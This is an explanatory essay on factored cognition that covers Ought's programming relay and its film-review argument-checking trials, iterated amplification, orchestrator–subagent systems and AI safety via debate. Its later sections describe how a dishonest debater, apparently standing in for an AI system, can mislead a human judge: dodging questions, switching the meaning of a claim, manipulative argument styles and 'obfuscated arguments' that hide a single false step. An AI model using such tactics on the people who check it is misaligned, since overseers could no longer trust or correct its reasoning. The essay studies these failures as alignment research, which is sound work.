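# Orchestrator–subagent systems as tests of factored cognition

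## What factored cognition claims, and what would test it

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can do hard thinking by dividing it into many small, mostly independent pieces and giving each piece to a worker who knows little about the whole. Its best-known statement is *Factored Cognition*, a project page by Ought, a non-profit that was presenting work on the idea by 2018. Ought was interested in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Several proposals for solving that problem depend on the hypothesis, especially Paul Christiano's iterated amplification.

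By 2026, systems that work much like factored cognition have become ordinary software. One instance of a language model, the orchestrator, divides a task among other instances, its subagents, and combines their results. Whether the success of these systems proves the older factored cognition hypothesis depends on what the hypothesis claims, and people have stated it in versions of very different strength.

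### Fifteen minutes and a hundred copies

In fifteen minutes at a computer, you could answer questions that require looking up facts, doing some sums and weighing a few considerations. You probably could not explain what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like if you had never studied that kind of physics. Now suppose that during those fifteen minutes you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy is as able and motivated as you are and also has fifteen minutes by its own clock, but it runs so fast that you get its answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of yourself. The next step gives each copy 100 copies of its own, and so on.

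If everyone, including the person at the top, spends fifteen minutes, one level of delegation takes 101 workers and a little over 25 hours of work. Two levels take 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers and about 2,525 hours, more than a full working year. A third level brings the total to about 252,500 hours, or some three working lives.

It is hard to get the results of all that labour to the top. The 2,525 hours reach the first person as 100 answers, and fifteen minutes is 900 seconds, so someone who uses every assistant has nine seconds to write each question and read the reply. No one in the tree ever understands more than a person can learn in fifteen minutes. In principle, such a tree can carry out any algorithm, because workers can pass instructions and intermediate results to each other much as the parts of a computer program do. So if the tree fails at a problem, the likely reason is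 that no one in it could understand enough in fifteen minutes to work out how to set the problem up.

Some problems are easy to divide into subproblems. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. One worker compares how useful the designs are, another compares their costs, and a third looks for risks. The first can ask other workers which groups of passengers each design serves badly, and the second can ask what comparable projects cost. The final answer also includes a value judgement, because someone must decide how much money a shorter wait is worth. Ought's physics question looks harder to divide. A student normally reaches such a question after months of exercises, and the tree would have to replace what the student learned in that time with written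 notes that a stranger can use in minutes.

The strongest form of the hypothesis that Ought set out to test is that any cognitive task, meaning any task whose aim is to provide information or answer a question, can be divided repeatedly until each piece is self-contained and one person can do it in about ten minutes. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a report on an experiment in which programmers worked in ten-minute turns, Goldhaber and Evans (2020) asked more cautiously whether complex tasks can be divided this way into parts that are easier than the original. Their standard for "self-contained" is still demanding. If the whole task is a hard physics problem, someone should be able to do a part without ever having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics. The exact time limit, whether ten minutes or fifteen, matters little as long as no worker has time to understand the whole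 task.

### Amplification, distillation and HCH

Amplification means making a worker more capable by letting it delegate to copies or assistants, without retraining it. Christiano's *Capability Amplification* describes it more generally as a transformation that turns a weak policy (a way of choosing what to do) into a stronger one, typically by using more computation. A tree of 10,101 people is a form of amplification, but it is too expensive to use for one answer. Distillation addresses this cost by training a single model to reproduce, in one pass, what the whole group produces.

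Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes the combination compactly. Let M be a model and H a human. Amp(M) is the procedure in which H answers a question with access to M. Imitative amplification, the simplest version of Christiano's idea, consists of training M to imitate Amp(M), over and over. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
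2. M answers the smaller question. H may ask several more.
3. H answers Q in the light of M's replies.
4. Training adjusts M so that it gives H's final answer to Q directly.
5. The improved M takes the place of the old one, and the next round begins.

Suppose, as an idealisation, that M learns to copy H's answers perfectly in each round of training, and that H may ask M 100 questions before answering. In the first round M produces noise, so H ignores it and M learns to do what one person can do in a quarter of an hour. In the second round each of M's 100 answers represents one person's work, so M learns to match 101 people, including H. In the third round each answer represents the work of 101 people, so M learns to match 1 + 100 × 101 = 10,101 people, the same number as in the two-level tree. Each training question in that round still takes only a quarter of an hour of one person's time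 and 100 calls to M. The scheme is attractive because the simulated labour grows about a hundredfold per round while the real labour per question stays the same. Real training copies imperfectly, and errors can accumulate from one round to the next.

Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network guesses good moves, a search through possible continuations improves on those guesses (amplification), and training teaches the network to guess what the search would have chosen (distillation). An important difference is that the rules of Go determine who won, which provides an outside check on the process, and Christiano's scheme has no such check. Its standard for a good answer exists only in how the human divides the question and combines the replies.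 Alignment researchers wanted a method that works without an outside score, because many of the things people care about don't have one, but the results then depend heavily on how well the question is divided.

If the loop ran until M and Amp(M) gave the same answers to everything, further training would change nothing. Christiano calls this end point HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers a question with help from imitations of that same human, who have the same help, and so on without end. Nobody can build it, since, as Hubinger notes, training would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. But it helps people reason about what amplification aims at, because they can ask how HCH would answer a question and whether they would trust it.

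Christiano and colleagues discard the tree once it has produced the training answers. They expect the trained model to solve problems by its own methods, perhaps without dividing them, and they say that dividing an interesting problem can be much less efficient than considering it all at once. They need division to provide only a modest improvement. If ten copies of a model working together do ten per cent better than one copy, the single copy already has something to learn from the group.

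### Two claims that need separate evidence

Cotra lists three properties that amplification seems to need: distillation preserves alignment, amplification preserves alignment, and at least some human experts can keep applying amplification until they reach arbitrarily high capability. Cotra adds that Ought was gathering evidence on the last two. Factored cognition therefore involves both a capability claim, that divided work can match undivided work, and an alignment claim, that a group of well-behaved workers behaves well as a group.

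Evidence that a divided system is capable is not evidence that it is aligned, or the reverse. A team might prove a theorem even though half its members made up results, as long as something caught the made-up results. A tree of scrupulous agents might achieve nothing, or might carry out, one harmless step at a time, a plan that every agent would have refused on seeing it whole. Hubinger therefore assesses the alignment and capability of HCH separately. Its alignment depends heavily on which humans are in the tree and what they do. Its capability depends on whether those humans can always break a task that is too hard for them into easier ones. Hubinger points out that this could fail if some hard problems need flashes of insight that trees of people cannot reproduce, in which case amplification will do worse than other methods. A commenter on Goldhaber and Evans treated the factored cognition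 hypothesis as entirely a claim about capability, but argued that safety researchers should still care about it, because if divided systems cannot compete, developers will have strong incentives to build something else, which may not be aligned.

The capability claim is also ambiguous, because "match" needs a baseline. For a single round of amplification to work, a person with 100 assistants only has to beat the same person working alone for the same fifteen minutes. The strong hypothesis requires much more, something like the 10,101-worker tree keeping up with one capable person who has a free year. A company choosing what to build will compare the tree with the best system anyone has trained by any method, at the same cost. The same experiment can easily meet the first standard and fall far short of the other two, so knowing that dividing the work helped is of little use without knowing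 what resources the undivided worker had.

The loop might also improve for a while and then stall at a level where no human sees how to divide the remaining problems. Cotra's third property would rule this out. It holds that anyone above some threshold of general ability, given unlimited time and memory and assistants of similar intelligence, could eventually solve whatever an arbitrarily intelligent system could. This is a very large assumption, and it's hard to imagine an experiment that would establish it, but experiments can at least find where division stalls early.

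### How an orchestrator works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how a present-day orchestrator–subagent system works. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Subagents in the SDK*, the main agent starts a subagent by calling a tool and supplying a written brief. The software then creates a new model instance with a fresh context window (the text an instance can take into account at one time). The new instance receives the brief, its own standing instructions, descriptions of the tools it may use and, by default, a file of notes about the project. It does not receive the user's conversation with the main agent or anything the main agent has read, so the main agent has to put any earlier decision the work depends on into the brief.

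The subagent may open dozens of files as it works, but it sends back only its final message, so the main agent never sees the files. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, where you can follow a tangent without losing the main thread. Several subagents can run at once, which is called fan-out, so a style check, a security scan and a review of the tests together take only as long as the slowest of them.

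Subagents can also start subagents. Anthropic added this to Claude Code in June 2026 (release notes, *Week 24 · June 8–12, 2026*), and the default settings now allow up to three layers below the main agent and 20 subagents running at once. This is roughly Ought's tree with a model at the top instead of a person. Questions go down the tree, answers come back up, and workers in the middle can delegate too.

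These systems resemble factored cognition less closely than the outline suggests, though. Subagents aren't limited to the equivalent of fifteen minutes. Anthropic lets developers set the point at which the software condenses a subagent's history anywhere from 100,000 to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Even the lower figure is around 75,000 English words, while a person reads perhaps 4,000 in fifteen minutes. Some subagents can message other named agents in the same session, so communication doesn't have to follow the tree. A special kind of subagent, called a fork, starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. Agents with permission to edit files can also leave their work where other agents will find it, whether or not anyone asked a question.

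### Five conditions for a full test

A full test of factored cognition would meet five conditions. Together they amount to HCH cut down to a size that someone could run.

1. Budgets are small, so that no worker has time to grasp the whole task.
2. Subtasks are self-contained: a worker can do one without knowing the larger task it serves.
3. Workers affect each other only through messages, the question that goes down and the answer that comes up.
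4. The workers choose the division themselves, and can repeat it at every level.
5. The parts are ones that a human can check.

Small budgets matter partly because they make it easier to collect training data. Ought wanted to train models on recordings of people thinking, and the only concrete way it knew to do this was to record them taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. Researchers can collect far more samples of what people do in ten minutes than of what they do in ten years. The budget also affects what an experiment measures. A worker with a whole day can think the problem through in the ordinary way, so a good result mainly reflects the worker's ability.

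An orchestrator can easily satisfy the message condition while breaking the condition that subtasks be self-contained. If it pastes the entire problem into every brief, it communicates only by message, but each subagent knows the whole problem. The message condition is meant to ensure that everything influencing a worker is written down where someone can look for the source of a mistake. A shared folder weakens this, because one agent's half-finished notes can influence another without either having asked anything. Messages need not be short, though. Ought's prototype software, Mosaic, let questions contain pointers to other material, so a worker could ask about a book without copying it out.

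Experimenters can most easily weaken a test of factored cognition by dividing the task themselves. A researcher who works out the division beforehand may have done the hardest thinking before the first worker starts. When Christiano and colleagues tried their training loop on small algorithmic puzzles, a hand-written program did the dividing, and they conceded that the results gave no evidence on whether humans can divide interesting real-world tasks. Repetition also matters because the promise of amplification depends on dividing tasks over many levels. One level of 100 assistants multiplies a person's labour by only about a hundred.

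The last condition belongs mostly to the alignment claim. In a 2022 tutorial also called *Factored Cognition*, Ought contrasted systems in which people supervise the steps of reasoning with systems in which people supervise only the final result, and valued division because it makes the steps explicit. In mathematics, much of the checking can be done by a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. A person can then accept a proof after confirming that the formal statement of the theorem means what it should, without following the argument. This works well for the capability claim, but it helps less if the goal is for humans to understand how the system reasons.

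A system can do very well without meeting these conditions, because dividing labour has benefits that don't depend on the workers being small or ignorant. Anthropic gives four reasons to use subagents: they keep clutter out of the main conversation, they run in parallel, they can carry specialised instructions, and the developer can restrict their tools. All four apply just as well to a subagent that works for hours and knows what the project is for. Repeated attempts also help, even when nobody divides the problem. Suppose one agent has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem. If 20 agents attempt the whole problem independently, and a proof assistant can recognise a correct solution, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, about 88 per cent. The group does far better than its members, which is all that the low bar of amplification requires.

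Failed experiments also need careful interpretation. Hubinger points out that amplification requires only the kind of person whose work would become training data to be good at breaking tasks down, not every untrained person. If beginners do badly on a first attempt, that may mainly show that the skill takes practice. Human experiments are also far smaller than the trees in the theory. A hundred volunteers working fifteen minutes each supply 25 hours of labour, about what the thought experiment reaches by its first level of delegation.

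## Programmers solving problems in ten-minute turns

In 2017 Buck Shlegeris, who would soon co-write the amplification paper with Christiano and Amodei, was reading Christiano's posts and thought the idea might make a fun game. A game master emails a hard programming problem to the first player, who has ten minutes to write back with the email the second player should receive. The game continues with a new player each turn until someone solves the problem. Shlegeris's example was a problem he thought he had a 75 per cent chance of solving in five hours but didn't expect to get far on in ten minutes.

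Shlegeris also guessed how a good team would play. The first player might think of three approaches and put four tasks at the top of the email: three to look into each approach and summarize how promising it is, and a fourth to read the summaries and pursue whichever looks best. Each later player takes the top task and may replace it with several smaller ones. Computers use the same method, a stack of pending tasks, to run programs that call themselves. So a chain of people who kept strictly to such a list could in principle work through Ought's whole tree, one worker at a time.

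Ought ran the game from September to November 2018. Ben Goldhaber built the software, called Relay, which replaced the email with a shared Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and a working program. One of the simpler ones is to count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then the document and code went to someone who had seen none of the earlier work, and so on until a player computed an answer that Project Euler's automatic checker accepted. Nobody told the players how to divide the work, because Ought wanted to see which strategies they would come up with.

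### Four problems out of forty

A total of 103 programmers volunteered. They started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours between them and solved four.

Part of the reason is that the volunteers collectively spent little time on each problem. Only 25 of the problems drew a chain of more than five people, so each of the other 15 got at most fifty minutes of work. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need between 20 and 90 minutes to solve a problem alone. In a slightly earlier count, Ought (2018) recorded 281 turns, or about seven turns (70 minutes) per problem. A lone programmer limited to 70 minutes per puzzle would probably have left some unfinished too.

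The relay's total time on the four solved problems was 240 minutes, about 1.7 times the estimated 141 minutes for one person. Each of the 24 turns therefore produced, on average, just under six minutes' worth of solo progress. The other four minutes went on reading, handing over and presumably some repeated work. That rate is respectable, but it overstates the relay's performance because it leaves out every chain that got stuck. The other 44 hours of work produced no accepted answers.

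Still, if the solo estimates are about right, nobody working alone for ten minutes would have solved any of the four. The relay therefore met the minimum standard for amplification, but it didn't match one person who had enough time to finish.

Goldhaber and Evans traced several chains turn by turn, with very different outcomes.

| Problem | Turns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved |
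| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, with real progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Unsolved, with an answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, with a one-line bug in the code |

In Prize Strings, a school gives a prize for attendance, and a child loses it by being late more than once or absent three days in a row. The task is to count the attendance records that win the prize. *Problem 191*, by the programmer Brumme, reprints the puzzle with its worked example, in which 43 of the 81 possible records over four days win. The puzzle suited the relay because a newcomer can understand the rules in a minute. A program can build the records day by day while tracking only whether the child has been late yet and how many absences the record currently ends with, which makes six cases. Players can also test a program quickly, since one that doesn't return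 43 for four days is wrong.

For the same reason, Prize Strings is weak evidence for factored cognition. All three players could understand the entire problem, so they only needed to pass along unfinished work.

### How the turns disappeared

One of the players later compared the relay to returning to your own project after a break. If your notes don't record what you tried and what to do next, you have to work that out before you can start. Sometimes this player understood the problem and the work so far quickly enough to add something. At other times, the player found a ten-page document listing everything that earlier players had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took all ten minutes, leaving no time even to reword the problem for the next person.

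A person reads perhaps 2,700 words in ten minutes, so ten full pages take more than one turn to read. If reading takes four minutes of each turn, six remain for work, and the chain is slower than one person. If reading takes nine minutes, the chain needs ten turns to do what one person does in ten minutes. If it takes all ten, the chain stops, and adding players doesn't help because each has the same document to read in the same time. Players who run short of time also tend to leave hurried notes, which makes the document worse for the next player. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, the notes became so messy that some players spent their turns tidying them and writing out next steps.

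Inexperience made this worse. Ought found that for the group to do well, players had to make small contributions that left the next person better placed, instead of making as much progress on the problem as they could. Players typically needed several attempts to get a feel for this. The 98 people who had signed up by then had taken 281 turns, an average of under three each, and a smaller group did much of the work, so many volunteers probably stopped before they had learned how to play.

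The longest chain failed for another reason. Its task, Project Euler's *Step Numbers*, is to count the pandigital step numbers below 10⁴⁰. In a step number, neighbouring digits always differ by one, as in 45656, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. No computer can go through 10⁴⁰ numbers one at a time, but a program can build the numbers digit by digit, keeping track of only the latest digit, how many digits are still to come, and which digits have appeared so far. Programmers usually store the digits that have appeared as a bitmask, a row of ten on/off switches, one per digit. Brumme's program in *Problem 178* does this with a table of 409,600 entries and finishes in under a hundredth of a second.

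The relay's code had the same kind of bitmask, but one line wrongly marked each number's first digit as unused. A program with this mistake leaves out 9876543210, a pandigital step number, because its only 9 is the first digit. It still counts 89876543210, because the 8 appears again later. The total is too low but not obviously wrong, and the mistake was still there when the last of the 41 players finished. By then the chain had taken almost seven hours, more than four times the longest solo estimate for any of the problems.

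Goldhaber and Evans attribute this to the size of the problem, since ten minutes was too short to find one bad line. Even forty-one short looks at the code were no substitute for a long one. Checking code takes much longer than reading it, because a player has to understand both the puzzle and the approach earlier players chose.

However, a well-chosen test would have exposed the bug. Exactly one ten-digit number is both pandigital and a step number, 9876543210 (the reverse order starts with a zero), and a program with the faulty line finds none. A player who knew only the definition of the puzzle could write that test in a few minutes. Unlike Prize Strings, the puzzle comes with no worked count for a small case, so somebody had to think of the test. The failure is therefore poor evidence that the task couldn't be divided, since the missing test was a small, self-contained piece of work that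 apparently nobody assigned.

### What helped

Without prompting, players developed useful habits, such as labeling their notes with square brackets and striking through abandoned ideas so that the next person could see what to skip. Ought listed three strategies that seemed to help: spending part of a turn planning for the next one, for instance by restating the problem more simply; writing tests for parts of the solution; and keeping a list of tasks that separated good next steps from tasks still too vague to start. This task list is close to the one Shlegeris had imagined.

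The player who described the ten-page documents made the most progress when someone had already written down a clear next step. One problem about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The same player noted that such self-contained subtasks weren't always available, mainly when hunting for bugs.

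Goldhaber took two lessons from watching people play. Players needed software that let them show their successor only the relevant notes, with the detail hidden until someone wanted it. They also needed to decide early what each piece of work should hand back to whoever asked for it. If a player knows that the next person needs a function that takes a number and returns yes or no, the job is easier to specify and its result is easier to use.

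A reader of the write-up proposed reserving one turn in every few for someone whose only job was to organise the notes. Players had already thought of this and described it as a strategy in at least one document, but nobody tested whether it would have helped. It would use up turns, but it might keep the reading time short enough for long chains to work. The role could also suit volunteers who write clearly but aren't strong at mathematics.

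### Why the authors drew almost no conclusion

Goldhaber and Evans said only that the relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than ordinary work on Project Euler problems. They hedged because nobody gave the same problems to similar programmers working alone, so the solo times are estimates. When a reader asked what the result meant for factored cognition, Goldhaber replied that there wasn't much to conclude, since the groups' difficulties could have come from the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software.

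The volunteers also varied in skill. Ought thought some of them couldn't have solved these problems with any amount of time, so it is hard to attribute a chain's failure to the ten-minute limit. The identical copies in Ought's thought experiment don't differ in skill. The volunteers were also strangers, with little reason to trust each other's code.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) describes a human experiment that did have a comparison group. In 2021 Tessler and colleagues had chains of eight people play unfamiliar video games. Each person had two lives and left a message for the next, and the chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. (In Liu's own experiments, chains of AI agents did worse than a single agent.) People can therefore pass on most of what they learn, at least about how to play a game. A half-finished program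 is probably harder to hand over, because the next person needs the details as well as the general idea.

Ought's experiment met some of the five conditions for a full test much better than others. Budgets were small, and the ten-minute limit was strict. Players chose how to divide the work, but a chain has levels only if players keep a task list and follow it, and the software didn't require this. Subtasks were self-contained only when a player happened to write them that way, and every player could read the original problem, which the strict standard rules out.

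Contact between players went well beyond messages because everyone worked in one document and one code file, and there was also a chat. This shared record did let Goldhaber and Evans see afterwards who had changed what. Anyone could check the code by running it, but the step-number bug shows how little that helps when nobody has time.

The shared document was probably the relay's most important departure from factored cognition. In a tree, a worker reads a question and perhaps some answers, however much work is going on elsewhere. In the relay, a worker faced everything that had happened so far, so the burden grew with the length of the chain. This made the relay harder than factored cognition should be, though it was easier in another way, because everyone knew the goal. Goldhaber and Evans accepted that their set-up is less relevant if tree-shaped division turns out to be what matters.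 Trees were slow, however. In Ought's trials that autumn with Mosaic, its tree software, reading-comprehension questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours.

Ought didn't continue with Relay. From March 2019 its participants divided the work of judging which of two answers was better, instead of the work of producing an answer. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), dividing any task of interesting complexity took extremely large trees of work, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

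## Judges who see one step of an argument

In Ought's factored evaluation, different judges each check one step of an argument, and a fixed rule combines their verdicts. Ought's eventual aim was for people who know nothing about a subject to spot-check experts' complex arguments about it. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, January 2020) reports a test on arguments about film reviews.

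### Forty-nine claims about Roger Ebert's reviews

An expert (an Ought employee) read a whole review by the film critic Roger Ebert. The expert then wrote a claim about it that was either at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, for example that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. Whether or not the claim was true, the expert argued for it with a few subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. A second expert who had also read the review added quotes to rebut each step, for instance by showing that a supporting quote was out of context.

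Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review. Some judges saw a subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. A judge read at most about 600 characters, while a review could run to 5,000. At least four people judged each step.

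Ought calls a full tree of this kind depth 2. It also tested the main claim with quotes but no subclaims (depth 1) and the main claim alone (depth 0). Depth 0 checked whether people could guess the answers without evidence. They couldn't, as their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and they got 20 of 51 right when they had to choose.

Ought turned the estimates into a verdict with a weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step in its tree passes. A step passes if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates exceeds a set threshold. If four judges say 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the 25th percentile is 17.5, so the step passes with a threshold of 15 and fails with a threshold of 20. A low percentile gives the most doubtful judges more influence.

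Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, of which 24 had true main claims and 25 had false ones. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted, and accuracy is the share of all verdicts that were right. (The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two further trees.)

| Depth | What the judges saw | Claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
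|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 2 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim and quotes | 11 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | The claim, subclaims and quotes | 11 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The perfect precision at depth 0 comes from only two accepted claims. Depth 2 was more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would have given an accuracy of 0.51, but not by a wide margin. The step from depth 1 to depth 2 matters most for factored cognition, because that's where dividing the argument further should start to help. Ten of the 11 claims accepted at depth 2 were true, against nine of the 11 at depth 1. A difference of one claim is no evidence of an improvement, and Ought didn't treat it as evidence.

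Ought also chose the settings after seeing the data. For each depth, it looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 0.80, so the high precision in the table is partly a result of this selection. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, precision at depth 2 falls to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75 per cent, precision is again 0.60, and recall drops to 0.25. Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 0.49.

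The best setting at depth 2 was the 1st percentile with a threshold of 23 per cent. With seven or eight judges per step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest estimate, so one very doubtful judge could cause a whole tree to be rejected. This probably worked because the judges were trusting. Their average estimate for most steps was above 50 per cent, even when the claim was false, so strong doubt from any judge was informative. But judges disagreed widely about the same step, and a rule that depends on the lowest estimate is unlikely to give stable results with a new group of people.

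### What the weakest-link rule costs

If judges wrongly reject one sound step in ten, and their mistakes are independent, a sound tree with 4.2 steps, the average at depth 2, passes with probability 0.9^4.2, or about 64 per cent. Ought's best setting accepted only 42 per cent of true claims. If all the trees for true claims were sound, that corresponds to rejecting nearly one sound step in five.

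Longer arguments make this much worse. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually let it judge harder claims. With the same 3.2 subclaims per claim as at depth 2, a depth-5 tree has about 150 steps. If judges wrongly rejected one sound step in ten, a sound tree of that size would pass about once in ten million attempts. To accept nine true claims in ten, they could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 1,400. Having several judges or agents vote on each step can lower the error rate, provided they don't all make the same mistake.

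When a claim is false, extra steps give the judges more chances to object. This helps only if a judge who sees just the flawed step can tell it is flawed, and in this experiment the judges often couldn't.

### Missing evidence and scattered context

Ought examined nine false claims that passed with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. In eight, the judges hadn't noticed that part of the claim had no evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the rest of the world although China had banned the film. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. These subclaims sound relevant, but the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political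 statement.

A careful judge could have caught this, because the gap was visible in the step itself. However, people struggle to notice that something is missing from a list when everything on it seems to fit, and so do AI agents. The second expert couldn't point out the gap either, because rebuttals had to be quotes, and a quote can't show that something is missing from a review.

In other cases the judges could not have spotted the error from the evidence they saw. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which could easily describe teenagers. The full review makes it fairly clear that they are immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate, but the clues are scattered and hard to fit into a short quote. Ought describes such claims as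 more than 60 per cent likely given the quote but less than 10 per cent likely given the quote and the whole review. Ambiguous or figurative evidence contributed to three of the nine errors.

The activists example is the more serious problem for factored cognition, because even better-trained judges would lack the information missing from the step. Ought proposed letting the second expert write rebuttals as claims, each supported by its own quotes. The claim "These characters are in their twenties" would probably have settled the matter, but only someone who had read the whole review would know to write it.

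Scattered evidence also led judges to reject true claims. Ebert might praise a film through a whole paragraph about the small humiliations its heroine puts up with, though no single sentence says much about the film's quality. At the same setting, judges rejected 12 true claims, and Ought thought that indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of them. Experts' mistakes in writing the claims or building the trees contributed to eight.

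The judges in this experiment worked under conditions much closer to factored cognition than the players in Ought's relay did. They had little to read, and most of them knew nothing beyond their own step. The pool of participants was small, so some people judged several steps from one tree, and Ought excluded the answers of anyone who reported knowing too much. But experts who had read the whole review divided the work for the judges, and they picked claims that suited a two-level tree. The experiment therefore tested whether people can check a division made by someone who knows the whole text, but not whether people with little context can make one.

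### Arguments with a mistake that nobody can find

Ought's judges checked every step, which becomes impossible when an argument has millions of them. Debate, a training method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to avoid this problem. Two AI systems defend different answers to a question in front of a human judge. They break the disagreement into smaller claims, choose one to pursue, and repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can settle. If each split halves the argument, 20 splits reduce a million steps to one. The judge needs to check only that step, as long as the honest debater always knows which half contains the mistake.

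In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate with people in place of the AI systems. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes debates over tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. An honest debater defended the right answer against an opponent who defended a wrong one by any means available. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates fell short of this even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour, because the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer the discussion away from weak points. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 369 people judged AI-written debates, manipulative styles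 of argument moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them.

The OpenAI team then made the debaters pick one small claim at a time and argue only about that. This made it harder to change the subject, but short claims are often ambiguous out of context. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but the water doesn't overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't change. The debater could switch meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. To prevent this, the researchers let a debater question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy couldn't know which meaning would be convenient later. For human debaters, a teammate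 who had seen only the earlier rounds could stand in for the copy.

The researchers found no comparable fix for another problem, which came up when Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to go equally far from each pipe, or somebody could build a perpetual-motion machine. But Barnes could also use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that one jet goes farther, and couldn't find the mistake in that argument.

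By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, had worked out a general recipe for such arguments, which they call obfuscated arguments. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps is wrong, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. If neither debater knows whether A is true, neither knows which step is wrong. The first debater can then split both steps in the same way, using new statements of uncertain truth. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, and only one is false. An honest opponent who is certain that F is false can say only that each small claim is about 99.9 per cent likely to be true. If the debate follows only one step at each split and the honest debater has to guess which, the chance of reaching the false claim is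 one in 1,024.

The same thing can happen with large numbers. A fast test can show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a cryptography challenge, is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim it has no factors by splitting the range of possible factors in two and asserting that neither half contains one. The honest debater knows this is wrong, but would have to factor the number to reliably say where the error is.

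Barnes and Christiano considered this example too easy to recognise, because an honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard. They worried more about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and these looked just like honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long chains that one error would break, and a dishonest opponent can always insist that there is a mistake somewhere. The partial honest arguments they wrote out already contained around 30 claims with fewer than half of the branches expanded. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single claim, and few people can judge a physics claim that precisely.

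The evidence for this is informal. The people building and attacking the arguments were mostly the researchers and their contractors, and when a reader asked whether they had tested how well other experts could find the hidden flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". But the recipe doesn't depend on the experiments, and it affects what the factored cognition hypothesis would achieve even if it were true. Barnes and Christiano take the hypothesis to be roughly that a long argument exists for the right answer, with steps a person can understand. If an equally plausible argument exists for a wrong answer, dividing the problem correctly doesn't help unless someone can tell the two apart. One of the researchers told a reader that amplification has the same problem. A model might divide a question into subquestions it can't answer, and people couldn't always tell this from a good division without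 working through the whole tree.

### Rewarding vague but accurate doubt

In an obfuscated debate, the honest debater has something true to say, namely that there is a mistake somewhere but probably not in any particular step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that a debater can win by saying this. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely things are. A debate goes like this:

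1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover divides its argument into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether the probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that subclaim, until it reaches a claim that a human can judge.

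At each level, the rules compare the estimator's earlier probability for a claim with what its new probabilities for the parts imply. If the two differ and the prover correctly predicted the direction, the prover gains and the estimator loses. At the last level, the human's judgment replaces the new probabilities.

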